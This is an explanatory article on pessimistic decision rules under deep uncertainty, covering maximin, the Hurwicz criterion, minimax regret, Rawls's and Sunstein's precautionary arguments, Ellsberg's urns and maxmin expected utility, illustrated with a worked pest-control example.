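# Pessimistic decision rules under deep uncertainty and their treatment of complex and unprecedented outcomes

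## Decisions without known probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a government or a machine) should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to weight each possible result by its probability and take the option with the best average. A pessimistic decision rule instead ranks options by how badly they could turn out. Such rules are most tempting when nobody can supply the probabilities needed to calculate an average, especially when the possible outcomes are complex or unprecedented.

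### Acts, states, outcomes and utility

A decision problem consists of acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option open to the agent, a state is a way the world might be that is outside the agent's control, and an outcome is what an act yields in a state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* presents these in the usual table, with a row for each act and a column for each state.

Suppose a region's farmers are losing crops to a pest. The authorities can keep the old chemical treatment (act A), switch to a field-tested substitute (act B), or release a novel organism that feeds on the pest (act C). Conditions may turn out good, middling or bad.

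| | Good state | Middling state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A: old treatment | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Act B: tested substitute | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Act C: novel organism | 100 | 60 | 0 |

The entries are utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an act is the average of its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Suppose the authorities trust a forecast that gives the good state a probability of 0.5, the middling state 0.3 and the bad state 0.2. Then act C has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 68. Act B has an expected utility of 56 and act A has 40, so an agent that maximises expected utility releases the organism.

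The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. If the numbers are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Only stretching or shifting the whole scale is harmless. For the same reason, the 0 in act C's row marks the bottom of this particular scale, 40 below the old treatment, and does not mean that nothing happens.

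### How much the agent knows

That calculation depended entirely on the forecast. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, trace the best-known classification of such problems to Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 distinguished certainty, "risk", where each outcome has a known probability, and "uncertainty", where the probabilities are unknown or meaningless. For pessimistic rules, a finer division into four conditions is more useful: known probabilities, several candidate probability distributions, no probabilities at all, and an incomplete list of outcomes.

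When probabilities are known, the agent can compute with them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of an activity with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

An agent with several candidate distributions has more than one forecast and no good ground for picking among them. In the pest example, three agronomists might each give different probabilities for the good, middling and bad states. Sunstein describes a similar case, which he calls bounded uncertainty, where the agent knows only that a probability lies within a band, say above 1% and below 10%. A band of 1.99% to 2% is almost ordinary risk, while a band of 1% to 99% leaves the agent with almost no knowledge.

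| Forecast | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Expected utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 40 | 56 | 68 |
| Mixed (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 40 | 44 | 38 |
| Gloomy (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 40 | 38 | 22 |

Each forecast favours a different act, so expected utility gives no single answer until somebody chooses a forecast.

Sometimes the agent can list the possible outcomes but knows nothing about their probabilities. Sunstein calls this pure Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. John Maynard Keynes's examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead. An obvious response is to treat every state as equally likely, which gives act C an average payoff of about 53, act B 50 and act A 40. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, since by assumption nothing supports equal odds over any other odds. The ranking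 also depends on how the states are divided. If the bad state is split into "bad and local" and "bad and spreading", with the payoffs unchanged and each of the four states given a probability of a quarter, act B now ranks first with 45, and C ties with A at 40. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, find the same problem in an example about ravens. If a birdwatcher starts to record whether non-black ravens are white or coloured, equal weighting shifts belief towards there being more non-black ravens, although nobody has seen a new bird.

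An incomplete list is a different problem. Philosophers and economists call it unawareness when an agent fails to conceive of some state, act or outcome that bears on the decision. The novel organism might carry a virus to the region's bees, and the payoff table has no column for that. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that anyone who writes down such a table is assumed to have already identified every contingency that matters. Most rules proposed for deeper uncertainty relax the requirement of a single probability distribution but keep this assumption.

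In practice, every table leaves something out. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made the state-by-act table standard, used the term "grand world" for a problem that specifies everything that might matter to the agent. Real agents solve "small world" versions. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, which says that using the small-world version is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to think the grand-world version would have the same answer. Long experience with the old treatment supports that belief for act A, but hardly anything supports it for act C.

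Writers use the terms for these decisions inconsistently. Thoma records one usage in which "uncertainty" covers cases where the agent can form its own probabilities and "ignorance" covers cases where it cannot. Sunstein instead keeps "ignorance" for not knowing what the harms might be. "Deep uncertainty" comes from operations research, which applies mathematical methods to planning, and Mogensen and Thorstad quote a two-part definition from one of the field's encyclopedias. Either the analyst can list several plausible alternatives but cannot say which are more likely, or, in the worse case, "what is known is only that we do not know."

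A complete list without probabilities falls under the first half of the definition, and an incomplete list under the second. Several candidate distributions are the debatable case. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that such imprecise probabilities could have a level of their own, just below ordinary statistical uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* has a wider definition, from the research organisation that developed much of the practical method: uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, the probability distributions or the value of the outcomes. The DMDU Society, the field's professional association, adds disagreement over which consequences to consider. On this broader usage deep uncertainty begins as soon as the agent cannot settle on one distribution, and of the four conditions only known probabilities fall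 outside it. (The pest example sets quarrels about value aside by fixing the utilities.)

### Learning from evidence

Evidence can narrow the range of forecasts by changing how strongly the agent believes in various world-models, which are hypotheses that assign probabilities to the outcomes of each act. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), a world-model takes in everything the agent has done and seen so far, plus its next action, and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward.

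Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise belief in such models. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a share of belief to each model. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each share by the probability of that evidence under the model, then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. Suppose the authorities entertain two models of the organism. In the first, it is a specialist that eats only the pest, and a glasshouse trial leaves the crop undamaged with probability 0.9. In the second, it is a generalist that also eats the crop, and the probability of an undamaged trial is 0.3. The authorities begin with half their belief on each. After one undamaged trial the products are 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. A second undamaged trial brings the shares to 0.9 and 0.1. In a third possible model, the organism behaves as a specialist under glass and as a generalist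 in open fields. Undamaged glasshouse trials have probability 0.9 under this model too, so however many there are, the ratio of its share to the pure specialist's stays as the prior set it.

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the Bayesian framework has no rigorous general method for choosing a prior. They propose the simplicity prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K). K, the hypothesis's description complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it in a fixed language. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. If the pure specialist took 10 bits and the model with an exception for open fields took 14, their starting weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/16,384. The second weight would still be a sixteenth of the first after any number of glasshouse trials. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio.)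 Every hypothesis that a program can express keeps some weight, however small.

One weakness of the method is that complexity depends on the choice of language. For any string of data, however intricate, someone could rig a machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the complexities given by natural, unrigged languages differ by no more than the length of a short translator between them. That difference is small when K runs to millions of bits, but it can matter for a decision that depends on the weights themselves, since even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The full method is also impossible to run, because it requires a sum over infinitely many programs (*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, 2025).

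### What "complex" can mean

A prospect's complexity can mean the length of its description, but an economist may mean only the number of distinct payoffs. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, work out when an agent's choices fit a formula of expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on the number of distinct prizes. By that count, acts B and C are equally complex, with three payoffs each, and act A is simpler, with one.

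The tie looks wrong to anyone who thinks C is the wilder gamble. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, explains that it arises because counting payoffs ignores how far apart they are. An even bet on winning or losing $100 has only two payoffs, while a lottery between a 50-cent loss and a 50-cent gain can have a hundred, all close to zero. Principi instead measures complexity as the average distance between a lottery's outcomes and the single outcome that best represents them. If the three states are equally likely and distance is measured in utility, act A scores 0, B about 13 and C about 33. Complexity in this sense is close to spread, so an aversion to it is hard to distinguish from ordinary risk aversion.

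Computer scientists are more likely to use "complexity" to mean the work needed to recognise something. For Cohen and Hutter, an event is a set of possible histories, and its complexity is the time and memory a program needs to decide whether the history so far belongs to that set. This measure can differ from description length in either direction. "The organism's DNA contains this stretch of ten thousand letters" takes a long time to write out, but a simple comparison is enough to check it. "The spraying crew took the shortest possible route round the region's thousand farms" takes one line but is laborious to check.

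Herbert Simon informally described a complex system as one whose many parts interact "in a nonsimple way". Sunstein says probabilities may be impossible to assign in a system of this kind, an ecosystem for example, because nobody can tell in advance how the parts will affect each other. He also lists the novelty of an event as a separate reason, and the two do not always occur together. A newly minted coin that nobody has tossed is new but simple. The old treatment works through the same complex interactions of insects, soil and weather as the novel organism would, but the farmers have seen enough harvests with it to write 40 in every column.

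### Where pessimism can enter

Authorities might refuse to release the organism for any of three reasons. They may focus on the worst outcome, since act C can yield 0 and the old treatment never yields less than 40. Maximin follows this reasoning by picking the act whose worst outcome is best. They may instead accept averages but be pessimistic about the world-model, judging each act by its average under the least favourable forecast they take seriously. For act C, that is the gloomy forecast, which gives an average of 22. Or they may worry about possibilities that have no column in the table, such as the virus and the bees, and give a low value to a single catch-all entry that stands for all of them.

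These three kinds of pessimism can favour different acts. Suppose the authorities discard the gloomy forecast and keep the hopeful and mixed ones. Pessimism about outcomes still favours the old treatment, whose worst outcome is 40, compared with 30 for the substitute. Pessimism about world-models now favours the substitute, whose lowest expected utility is 44. Pessimism about the remainder mainly affects the evaluation of the organism, the only one of the three acts that nobody has tried.

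## Rules that look at the worst outcome of each act

Authorities can apply pessimism about outcomes using only the payoff table, without any forecast. Around 1950, statisticians and economists worked out several rules for doing this.

### Maximin, the Hurwicz criterion and minimax regret

Maximin, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. Here it keeps the old treatment, whose worst outcome is 40, compared with 30 for the substitute and 0 for the organism. Textbooks often explain the rule as a game against an opponent called Nature, who sees the agent's act and then picks the state that hurts the agent most. This describes the arithmetic well but is a poor reason for adopting the rule, because the weather, unlike a human opponent in such a game, gains nothing from the agent's loss.

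The economist Leonid Hurwicz circulated a less gloomy rule in February 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he meant it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The agent picks a degree of optimism λ between 0 and 1 and scores each act as

λ × (best outcome) + (1 − λ) × (worst outcome).

The old treatment scores 40 for every value of λ. The substitute scores 30 + 40λ and the organism scores 100λ. The old treatment therefore scores highest when λ is below 0.25, the substitute between 0.25 and 0.5, and the organism above 0.5. Setting λ to 0 gives maximin.

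λ is not a probability. It attaches to the best outcome of each act, even when two acts do best in different states. An agent can discover its own λ by comparing a gamble that yields 100 in one state and 0 in the other with a sure payoff. If it is indifferent when the sure payoff is 30, its λ is 0.3.

Leonard Savage proposed a third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An act's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the highest payoff available in that state. The agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest.

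| | Good state | Middling state | Bad state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A: old treatment | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Act B: tested substitute | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Act C: novel organism | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Now the authorities choose the substitute. The old treatment, which maximin ranks first, ranks last because keeping it could mean passing up 60. Equal weighting still favours the organism. So people who agree on every number in the table can still defend any of the three acts.

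### Why only the extremes can matter

Neither maximin nor the Hurwicz criterion uses the 60 that the organism yields in the middling state. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, which first appeared in 1972, derived this disregard for intermediate outcomes from conditions that most people would accept at first sight. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states the result exactly. If an agent's choices satisfy the conditions, the agent's ranking of acts depends only on their best and worst outcomes, and improving either outcome of an act never makes that act less attractive. The theorem does not specify how the agent weighs the best outcome against the worst, so the Hurwicz formula is only one of the rules it permits.

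There are four conditions, counting the two about consistency as one. Consistency requires a single ranking of acts that stays the same when other acts are added to the menu or removed from it. Dominance requires that if an act is good enough to choose, any act that does at least as well in every state is good enough too. Relabelling requires that it make no difference which state has which name. Merging requires that if each act on the menu has the same payoff in one state as in another, the agent can treat the two as one state without changing its choice.

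Merging is meant to capture complete ignorance. Arrow and Hurwicz did not want to assume a fixed list of states, since an agent who knows nothing has no reason to prefer a detailed list to a coarse one.

The pest example can illustrate the proof with three imaginary acts: P, with payoffs (100, 0, 0), Q, with payoffs (0, 100, 100), and R, with payoffs (100, 100, 0). P and Q each have the same payoff in the second and third states, so the agent can merge those states. P becomes (100, 0) and Q becomes (0, 100). These differ only in how the states are labelled, so P and Q are equally good. Relabelling the original three states turns Q into R, so Q and R are also equally good, and therefore so are P and R. The organism's row, (100, 60, 0), is nowhere worse than P and nowhere better than R, so it must be as good as both, and the same would be true if the 60 were any other number between 0 and 100.

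A critic who finds that conclusion absurd has to reject one of the conditions behind it. Rejecting relabelling means treating some states as more credible than others, so the agent isn't completely ignorant. Minimising regret violates consistency, and weighting the states equally violates merging, as in the earlier example where the bad state was split.

Dominance seems the least promising principle to reject, and most people want a stronger version of it. R has a better outcome than P in the middling state and an equally good one in every other state, so surely R is better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that this stronger dominance principle cannot be combined with consistency, relabelling and merging. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion both violate stronger dominance, since they rate P and R as equal. The usual repair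 for maximin is leximin, which breaks ties on the worst outcome by comparing the second worst, then the third. Leximin correctly ranks R above P, but it also ranks Q above P, and that second ranking disappears once the two matching states are merged.

Gustafsson concludes that merging must be rejected. Economists had long treated dependence on how the states are divided as a fatal flaw in equal weighting, but he argues that every plausible rule has it. He suggests a principled way to divide them: two states are distinct if some possible act has different outcomes in them, and outcomes count as the same only when rationality requires indifference between them. He concedes that this would probably produce a vast number of states.

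Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, thinks the proposal gives terrible advice. It would have someone who has seen a thousand ravens, all black, bet that the next one isn't black, because finer colour distinctions add weight to non-black, as they did for the birdwatcher. Schwarz also doubts that agents ever lack probabilities altogether. On this view, the clash of conditions is unsurprising, because there is no good way to decide without probabilities.

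*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) draws the opposite conclusion from the same clash and criticises Hurwicz's rule for ignoring everything between the extremes. Giving the middle outcomes some weight would make the organism's 60 count. But a rule with fixed weights for the best, second-best and worst outcomes depends on how many states there are, so using it also means giving up merging.

### What each rule gives up

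The mathematician John Milnor had already compared the main rules through their axioms in *Games Against Nature* (1951). His results, which Maskin restates, show that a few conditions are enough to single out each rule. No rule meets all the conditions Milnor considered, and small changes to the pest example show where each one fails.

Maximin can change its choice when every act gets the same bonus in one state. Suppose the government promises relief worth 40 in the bad state, whatever the authorities have done. The relief doesn't change the differences between the acts in any state, so it arguably shouldn't affect the choice. But the worst outcomes are now worth 40 for the old treatment, 50 for the substitute and 40 for the organism, so maximin switches to the substitute. A pessimist can reasonably reply that the relief changes which state the farmers have most reason to fear, and that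 a rule meant to protect them from the worst should respond to that.

The Hurwicz criterion is also sensitive to the bonus, and it can rank a coin toss between two equally good acts below both of them. Acts with payoffs (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0) both score 100λ, so tossing a coin to decide between them should be no worse than choosing either. But the toss has expected utilities of (0, 50, 50) and scores only 50λ, so for any λ above 0 the agent prefers either act to the toss. Maximin avoids the problem because it scores all three options 0.

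Minimax regret handles the bonus well, since regret depends only on differences within a column. Its weakness is that adding an act nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose a consultant proposes a reckless gene-edited organism, with payoffs (130, 0, 0). The best achievable result in the good state rises from 100 to 130. The largest regrets become 90 for the old treatment, 60 for the substitute, 40 for the original organism and 60 for the new proposal. The authorities now switch from the substitute to the original organism, though nothing about either has changed. Anyone who can add proposals to the agenda could exploit this.

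| Rule | Choice in the pest example | What can change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Old treatment | A bonus paid whatever the agent does |
| Hurwicz criterion | Depends on λ | The same bonus; it can also rate a coin toss between two equally good acts below both |
| Minimax regret | Tested substitute | An extra act that the agent does not choose |
| Equal weights | Novel organism | Splitting a state into two identical ones |

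For a novel technology, the last two failures seem worse than the first. Nobody knows all the available acts or the natural way to divide up the states, so people can manipulate the list of acts or the division of states. A bonus that occurs in exactly one state, whichever act is chosen, is a rarer problem.

### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's flight

The best-known defence of maximin is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argued that maximin would suit people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He did not recommend it for life in general. Rawls set three conditions, which Sunstein quotes: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them; the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; and the rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly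 accept". The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold to the highest degree.

The pest example probably doesn't qualify. Without a forecast, it meets the first condition, and it meets the third if 0 means ruin for the farmers. But the organism could yield 100 instead of the guaranteed 40, and few farmers would be nearly indifferent to a gain that large.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone living in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying there. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires the person to stay in New York however small the chance of a crash.

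Rawls's restricted rule does not give this verdict, so the example does not count against it. Only the third of his conditions holds. The first fails because airlines' long safety records give the traveller a good estimate of the risk, and the second fails because the better job matters a great deal to the traveller.

The example is easy to repair, though, by replacing the airliner with an experimental aircraft that has no flight record. The traveller now has no usable probability and could still die, so two of Rawls's conditions hold, but the second fails because the Chicago job is still much better. Rawls remarks that the conditions work best in combination, which doesn't settle what to do when one fails. If the second condition is essential, maximin applies only where choosing safety means giving up almost nothing. If it isn't, the rule again forbids large gains because of a danger that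 might be tiny. Either way, the conditions that make maximin sensible concern gains and probabilities, which maximin itself ignores.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls distinguished the rule for choice from the principle that a society should favour its worst-off members, calling them "two very different things". He offered reasons for the principle that do not rely on the rule. Harsanyi's flight example therefore counts only against maximin as a general guide to uncertain choices, not against the principle of justice.

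### Maximin in regulation

Regulators face a version of the repaired example whenever a new technology has no track record. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, turned Rawls's three conditions into a precautionary principle for such cases. He illustrates it with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, where nobody knows the odds. Most people would give up the extra $50 to avoid the risk of the bullet. Gardiner applied the principle to climate change and genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power. Writing in 2024, Sunstein thinks the crops and nuclear examples look badly out of date, and he takes that as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

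One of the four objections Sunstein considers is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously avoid a catastrophe when they give up almost nothing by doing so. He grants that real disputes are rarely like that. Rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would raise energy prices, and aggressive rules against genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

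Another objection is that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because it rules out accepting a slightly worse worst case in exchange for any gain, however large. An ordinarily cautious person would accept that trade if the gain were large enough. Sunstein rejects this objection for pure uncertainty, because risk aversion describes how an agent responds to known odds, and under pure uncertainty the odds are unknown. He concedes that the objection can succeed when the agent knows a range of probabilities. If a terrible outcome has a probability somewhere between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin without qualification could mean giving up a great deal to remove a danger that is small even at the top of that range.

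The remaining two objections concern uncertainty itself. Milton Friedman followed Savage in holding that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to everything, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. This reply presumably wouldn't persuade Schwarz, who claims that a rational agent needs degrees of belief, whether or not they match known odds. Sunstein accepts the last objection, that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but thinks the exceptions matter.

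Sunstein's own advice depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what the agent loses by avoiding it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, and a ban brings neither, maximin supports the ban. Sunstein would consider allowing the technology if a $10 million loss is not very serious. He also describes a society that faces many hazards. Some might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and others are very bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90%. If the society spends whatever it takes on the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the harms that are almost certain to happen.

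This is close to the Hurwicz criterion without a stated λ. The organism's worst outcome is 40 lower than the old treatment's, and its best outcome is 60 higher. An agent that compares only those two gaps prefers the organism when λ is above 0.4. Sunstein leaves the weighing to judgment, whereas Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, would make it explicit.

Farber writes about catastrophes whose probability is hard to estimate because they are extremely rare or have never happened, such as climate tipping points, pandemics from new viruses and runaway AI. The US budget office's 2003 guidance, still in force when he wrote, told agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios but gave little advice on how to build them or use the results. He regards maximin as "a blunt tool" when precautions are expensive, and sees more promise in α-maxmin, which averages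 the best and worst cases with a weight of α (equal to 1 − λ) on the worst. In Farber's version, the cases are expected utilities under rival models, so the method is related to maxmin expected utility. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm and the other $10 billion, an official with an α of 0.7 who is otherwise neutral about risk would treat the harm as $7.3 billion.

The method appeals to Farber partly for political reasons. Officials have to state the best and worst cases worth considering and how pessimistic they mean to be, and legislators and journalists can challenge all three. But the method does not determine α, and a small change in α can change the decision. In the pest example, lowering α from 0.76 to 0.74 switches the choice from the old treatment to the substitute.

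### Dependence on the list of outcomes

Farber's question about which worst case is worth considering matters because maximin and its relatives give full weight to any worst case that is included. In an extreme example from Schwarz, two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case the other must pay a penny. Maximin requires refusing the offer, since losing a penny is worse than losing nothing, but it would require accepting if nobody had thought of the tetrahedron.

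The pest example is just as fragile. If an inspector points out that a contaminated batch of the old chemical could poison the wells, this adds a fourth state that resembles the middling one except for the outcome of the old treatment.

| | Good state | Middling state | Bad state | Contaminated batch | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A: old treatment | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Act B: tested substitute | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
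| Act C: novel organism | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Maximin now picks the substitute, whether contamination happens once a decade or once in ten thousand years. The Hurwicz criterion no longer picks the old treatment at any value of λ, because the substitute's best and worst outcomes are both better.

Minimax regret still picks the substitute in this table, but adding a different state can change its choice. If the contaminated batch is replaced with a state in which residues from the substitute ruin the export crop, with payoffs of 40, 15 and 60 for the three acts, the substitute's largest regret rises to 45 while the organism's stays at 40. The authorities would then switch to the organism because of a newly discovered danger in the substitute, although the old treatment is safe from that danger too.

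An obvious remedy is to consider only serious possibilities. Gardiner restricts the principle to outcomes that are "realistic", and Farber to those plausible enough to be worth considering. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgment of its probability. The cutoff is also abrupt, since an outcome just above it can decide the matter alone while one just below it counts for nothing. Climate science has cases near any such cutoff. Farber quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, on high-warming storylines that are extremely unlikely by definition but "cannot be ruled out".

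Analysts can also make the list longer. Farber describes RAND's robust decision making, in which computers test each policy against a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of possible futures. The analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign it and test it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, so the choice doesn't have to depend on a single bad case. But the futures are combinations of inputs to a model, so if the model leaves out bees, none of the futures will include the organism's virus killing them.

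Unfamiliar acts can even benefit from this. The old treatment has been used for decades, so its row includes rare accidents that inspectors have seen or investigated, while the organism's row includes only outcomes that people have imagined. If the authorities had not thought of the crop failure that gives the organism its 0, and the lowest figure in its row had been 45, maximin would have selected release.

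## Rules that take the worst case over a set of probability models

Under maximin, the possibility of a contaminated batch could determine the choice of treatment, however unlikely contamination is. The authorities can avoid this and still be pessimistic by judging each treatment by its lowest expected utility across the forecasts they take seriously. If all of those forecasts give contamination a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, the old treatment's expected utility falls from 40 to no lower than 39.97.

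### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known argument for such a rule comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) uses a version with two urns, each holding 100 red or black balls. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the second. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

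No single probability fits these choices. Suppose someone thinks the second urn yields black with probability p. Preferring to bet on black from the first urn means p is below 0.5, but preferring to bet on red from the first urn means 1 − p is below 0.5, so p is above 0.5. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two prizes.

Ellsberg also had a one-urn version, described by EconPort, an online library for teaching economics. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black has a probability below 1/3, and the second implies the same for yellow, although the two must add up to 2/3. The second pair of bets differs from the first only because yellow now wins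 in both, which an expected utility maximiser would ignore. It matters to people with these preferences because it gives the bet that includes black known odds of two in three.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. But he also thought the behaviour was "deliberate and orderly", and therefore that a separate decision rule might describe it.

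### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about the second urn to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them. Maxmin expected utility values an act f by its lowest expected utility over a set C of probability distributions:

value of f = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 0, and the person thinks the probability of black in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The rule then assigns a value of 40 to both bets on that urn, using a probability of black of 0.4 for the bet on black and 0.6 for the bet on red. Either bet on the first urn is worth 50. The rule reproduces the usual choices because it can use a different probability for each bet.

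The rule reduces to expected utility when the set contains one distribution, and to maximin when it contains every possible distribution, because the least favourable one then puts all its weight on the act's worst state. Between these extremes, how the rule ranks acts depends on which distributions are in the set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's best-known theorem, which appears in both the working paper and the 1989 journal version, gives the conditions under which an agent chooses this way. Most of these conditions are routine. For example, the agent can rank all acts consistently and never prefers an act that is worse in every state. The two distinctive conditions concern mixtures of acts. A mixture of two acts yields, in each state, a gamble at known odds between their outcomes.

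Under certainty independence, mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers. If the authorities prefer the substitute to the organism, they must still prefer it when a fair coin decides whether they get the act they chose or a guaranteed 40. Expected utility theory has a stronger independence condition, which applies to mixing with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger condition ignores hedging. The bets on black and on red from the second urn are equally good, so under that condition they must remain equally good when each is mixed with a bet on red. But a fair coin toss between black and red wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 50, while mixing red with red leaves a bet worth 40. Certainty independence avoids this problem because a sure outcome can't hedge anything.

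Uncertainty aversion is the condition that hedging between two equally good acts by mixing them is at least as good as choosing either one.

In outline, each act is valued in the proof at the utility of the sure outcome the agent finds equally good. Certainty independence means that doubling an act's payoffs doubles its value, and adding a constant to them adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion means that two acts combined are worth at least the sum of their separate values. For example, bets on black and red are worth 40 each, but holding both guarantees 100. A standard result in geometry then shows that any measure of value with these properties is the minimum of a collection of weighted averages, where the weights are the probability distributions in C.

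The agent's choices therefore determine exactly one closed and convex set, unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. The theorem does not require this set to be narrow or reasonable. Gilboa and Schmeidler also interpret C as the set of distributions that a statistician considers possible, and under this interpretation the theorem supports Wald's use of the worst case. An authority that wants advice needs this second interpretation, and must determine its set before it can choose.

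### Three models and three choices

Suppose the authorities have three models of the growing season. M1 and M2 are the earlier hopeful and mixed forecasts. M3 replaces the gloomy forecast with a gloomier one that rules out the good state.

| Model | Good, middling, bad | Share of belief | Act A: old treatment | Act B: tested substitute | Act C: novel organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 80% | 40 | 56 | 68 |
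| M2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 15% | 40 | 44 | 38 |
| M3 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 5% | 40 | 34 | 12 |

If the set contains only M1, the organism wins with 68. With M1 and M2, the substitute wins, as it did earlier, with a lowest value of 44. With all three models, the lowest values are 40, 34 and 12, and the old treatment wins. (The sets in the theorem also include every average of their members, but an act's expected utility under an average of two models lies between its values under each, so the minimum is the same.)

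Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a pessimism parameter, β, to decide which models to include in the set. It adds models one at a time, starting with the one it believes most, until their combined share of belief reaches β. When β is 0.7, the set contains only M1 and the agent chooses the organism. At 0.9 the set also includes M2 and the agent chooses the substitute, and at 0.96 it includes M3 as well and the agent chooses the old treatment. An agent that averaged over all three models, weighted by their shares, would choose the organism, which averages 60.7 compared with 53.1 for the substitute.

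Evidence changes the shares, so it also changes the set. After one good season, Bayesian updating eliminates M3 and gives M1 about 93% and M2 about 7%. An authority with a β of 0.96 now needs only M1 and M2 in its set, so it switches from the old treatment to the substitute. After a second good season, M1 has about 97%, and the same authority releases the organism. A bad first season would have left M1 with 58%, M2 with 27% and M3 with 15%, and even an authority with a β of 0.7 would have switched from the organism to the substitute.

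### How large the set should be

All three choices followed from the same models and the same rule, so the decision depends mostly on the size of the set. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set allows too many ways for a model to be wrong, the analysis may be of little use in making the decision. With a very small set, however, the rule is hardly pessimistic.

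Using a share of belief lets the set shrink as evidence accumulates, but it requires probabilities for the models, and an agent that trusts those probabilities could average over the models instead. A defender can reply that the shares only need to be roughly right. With a β of 0.7, for example, the choice is the same whenever M1's share is 70% or more.

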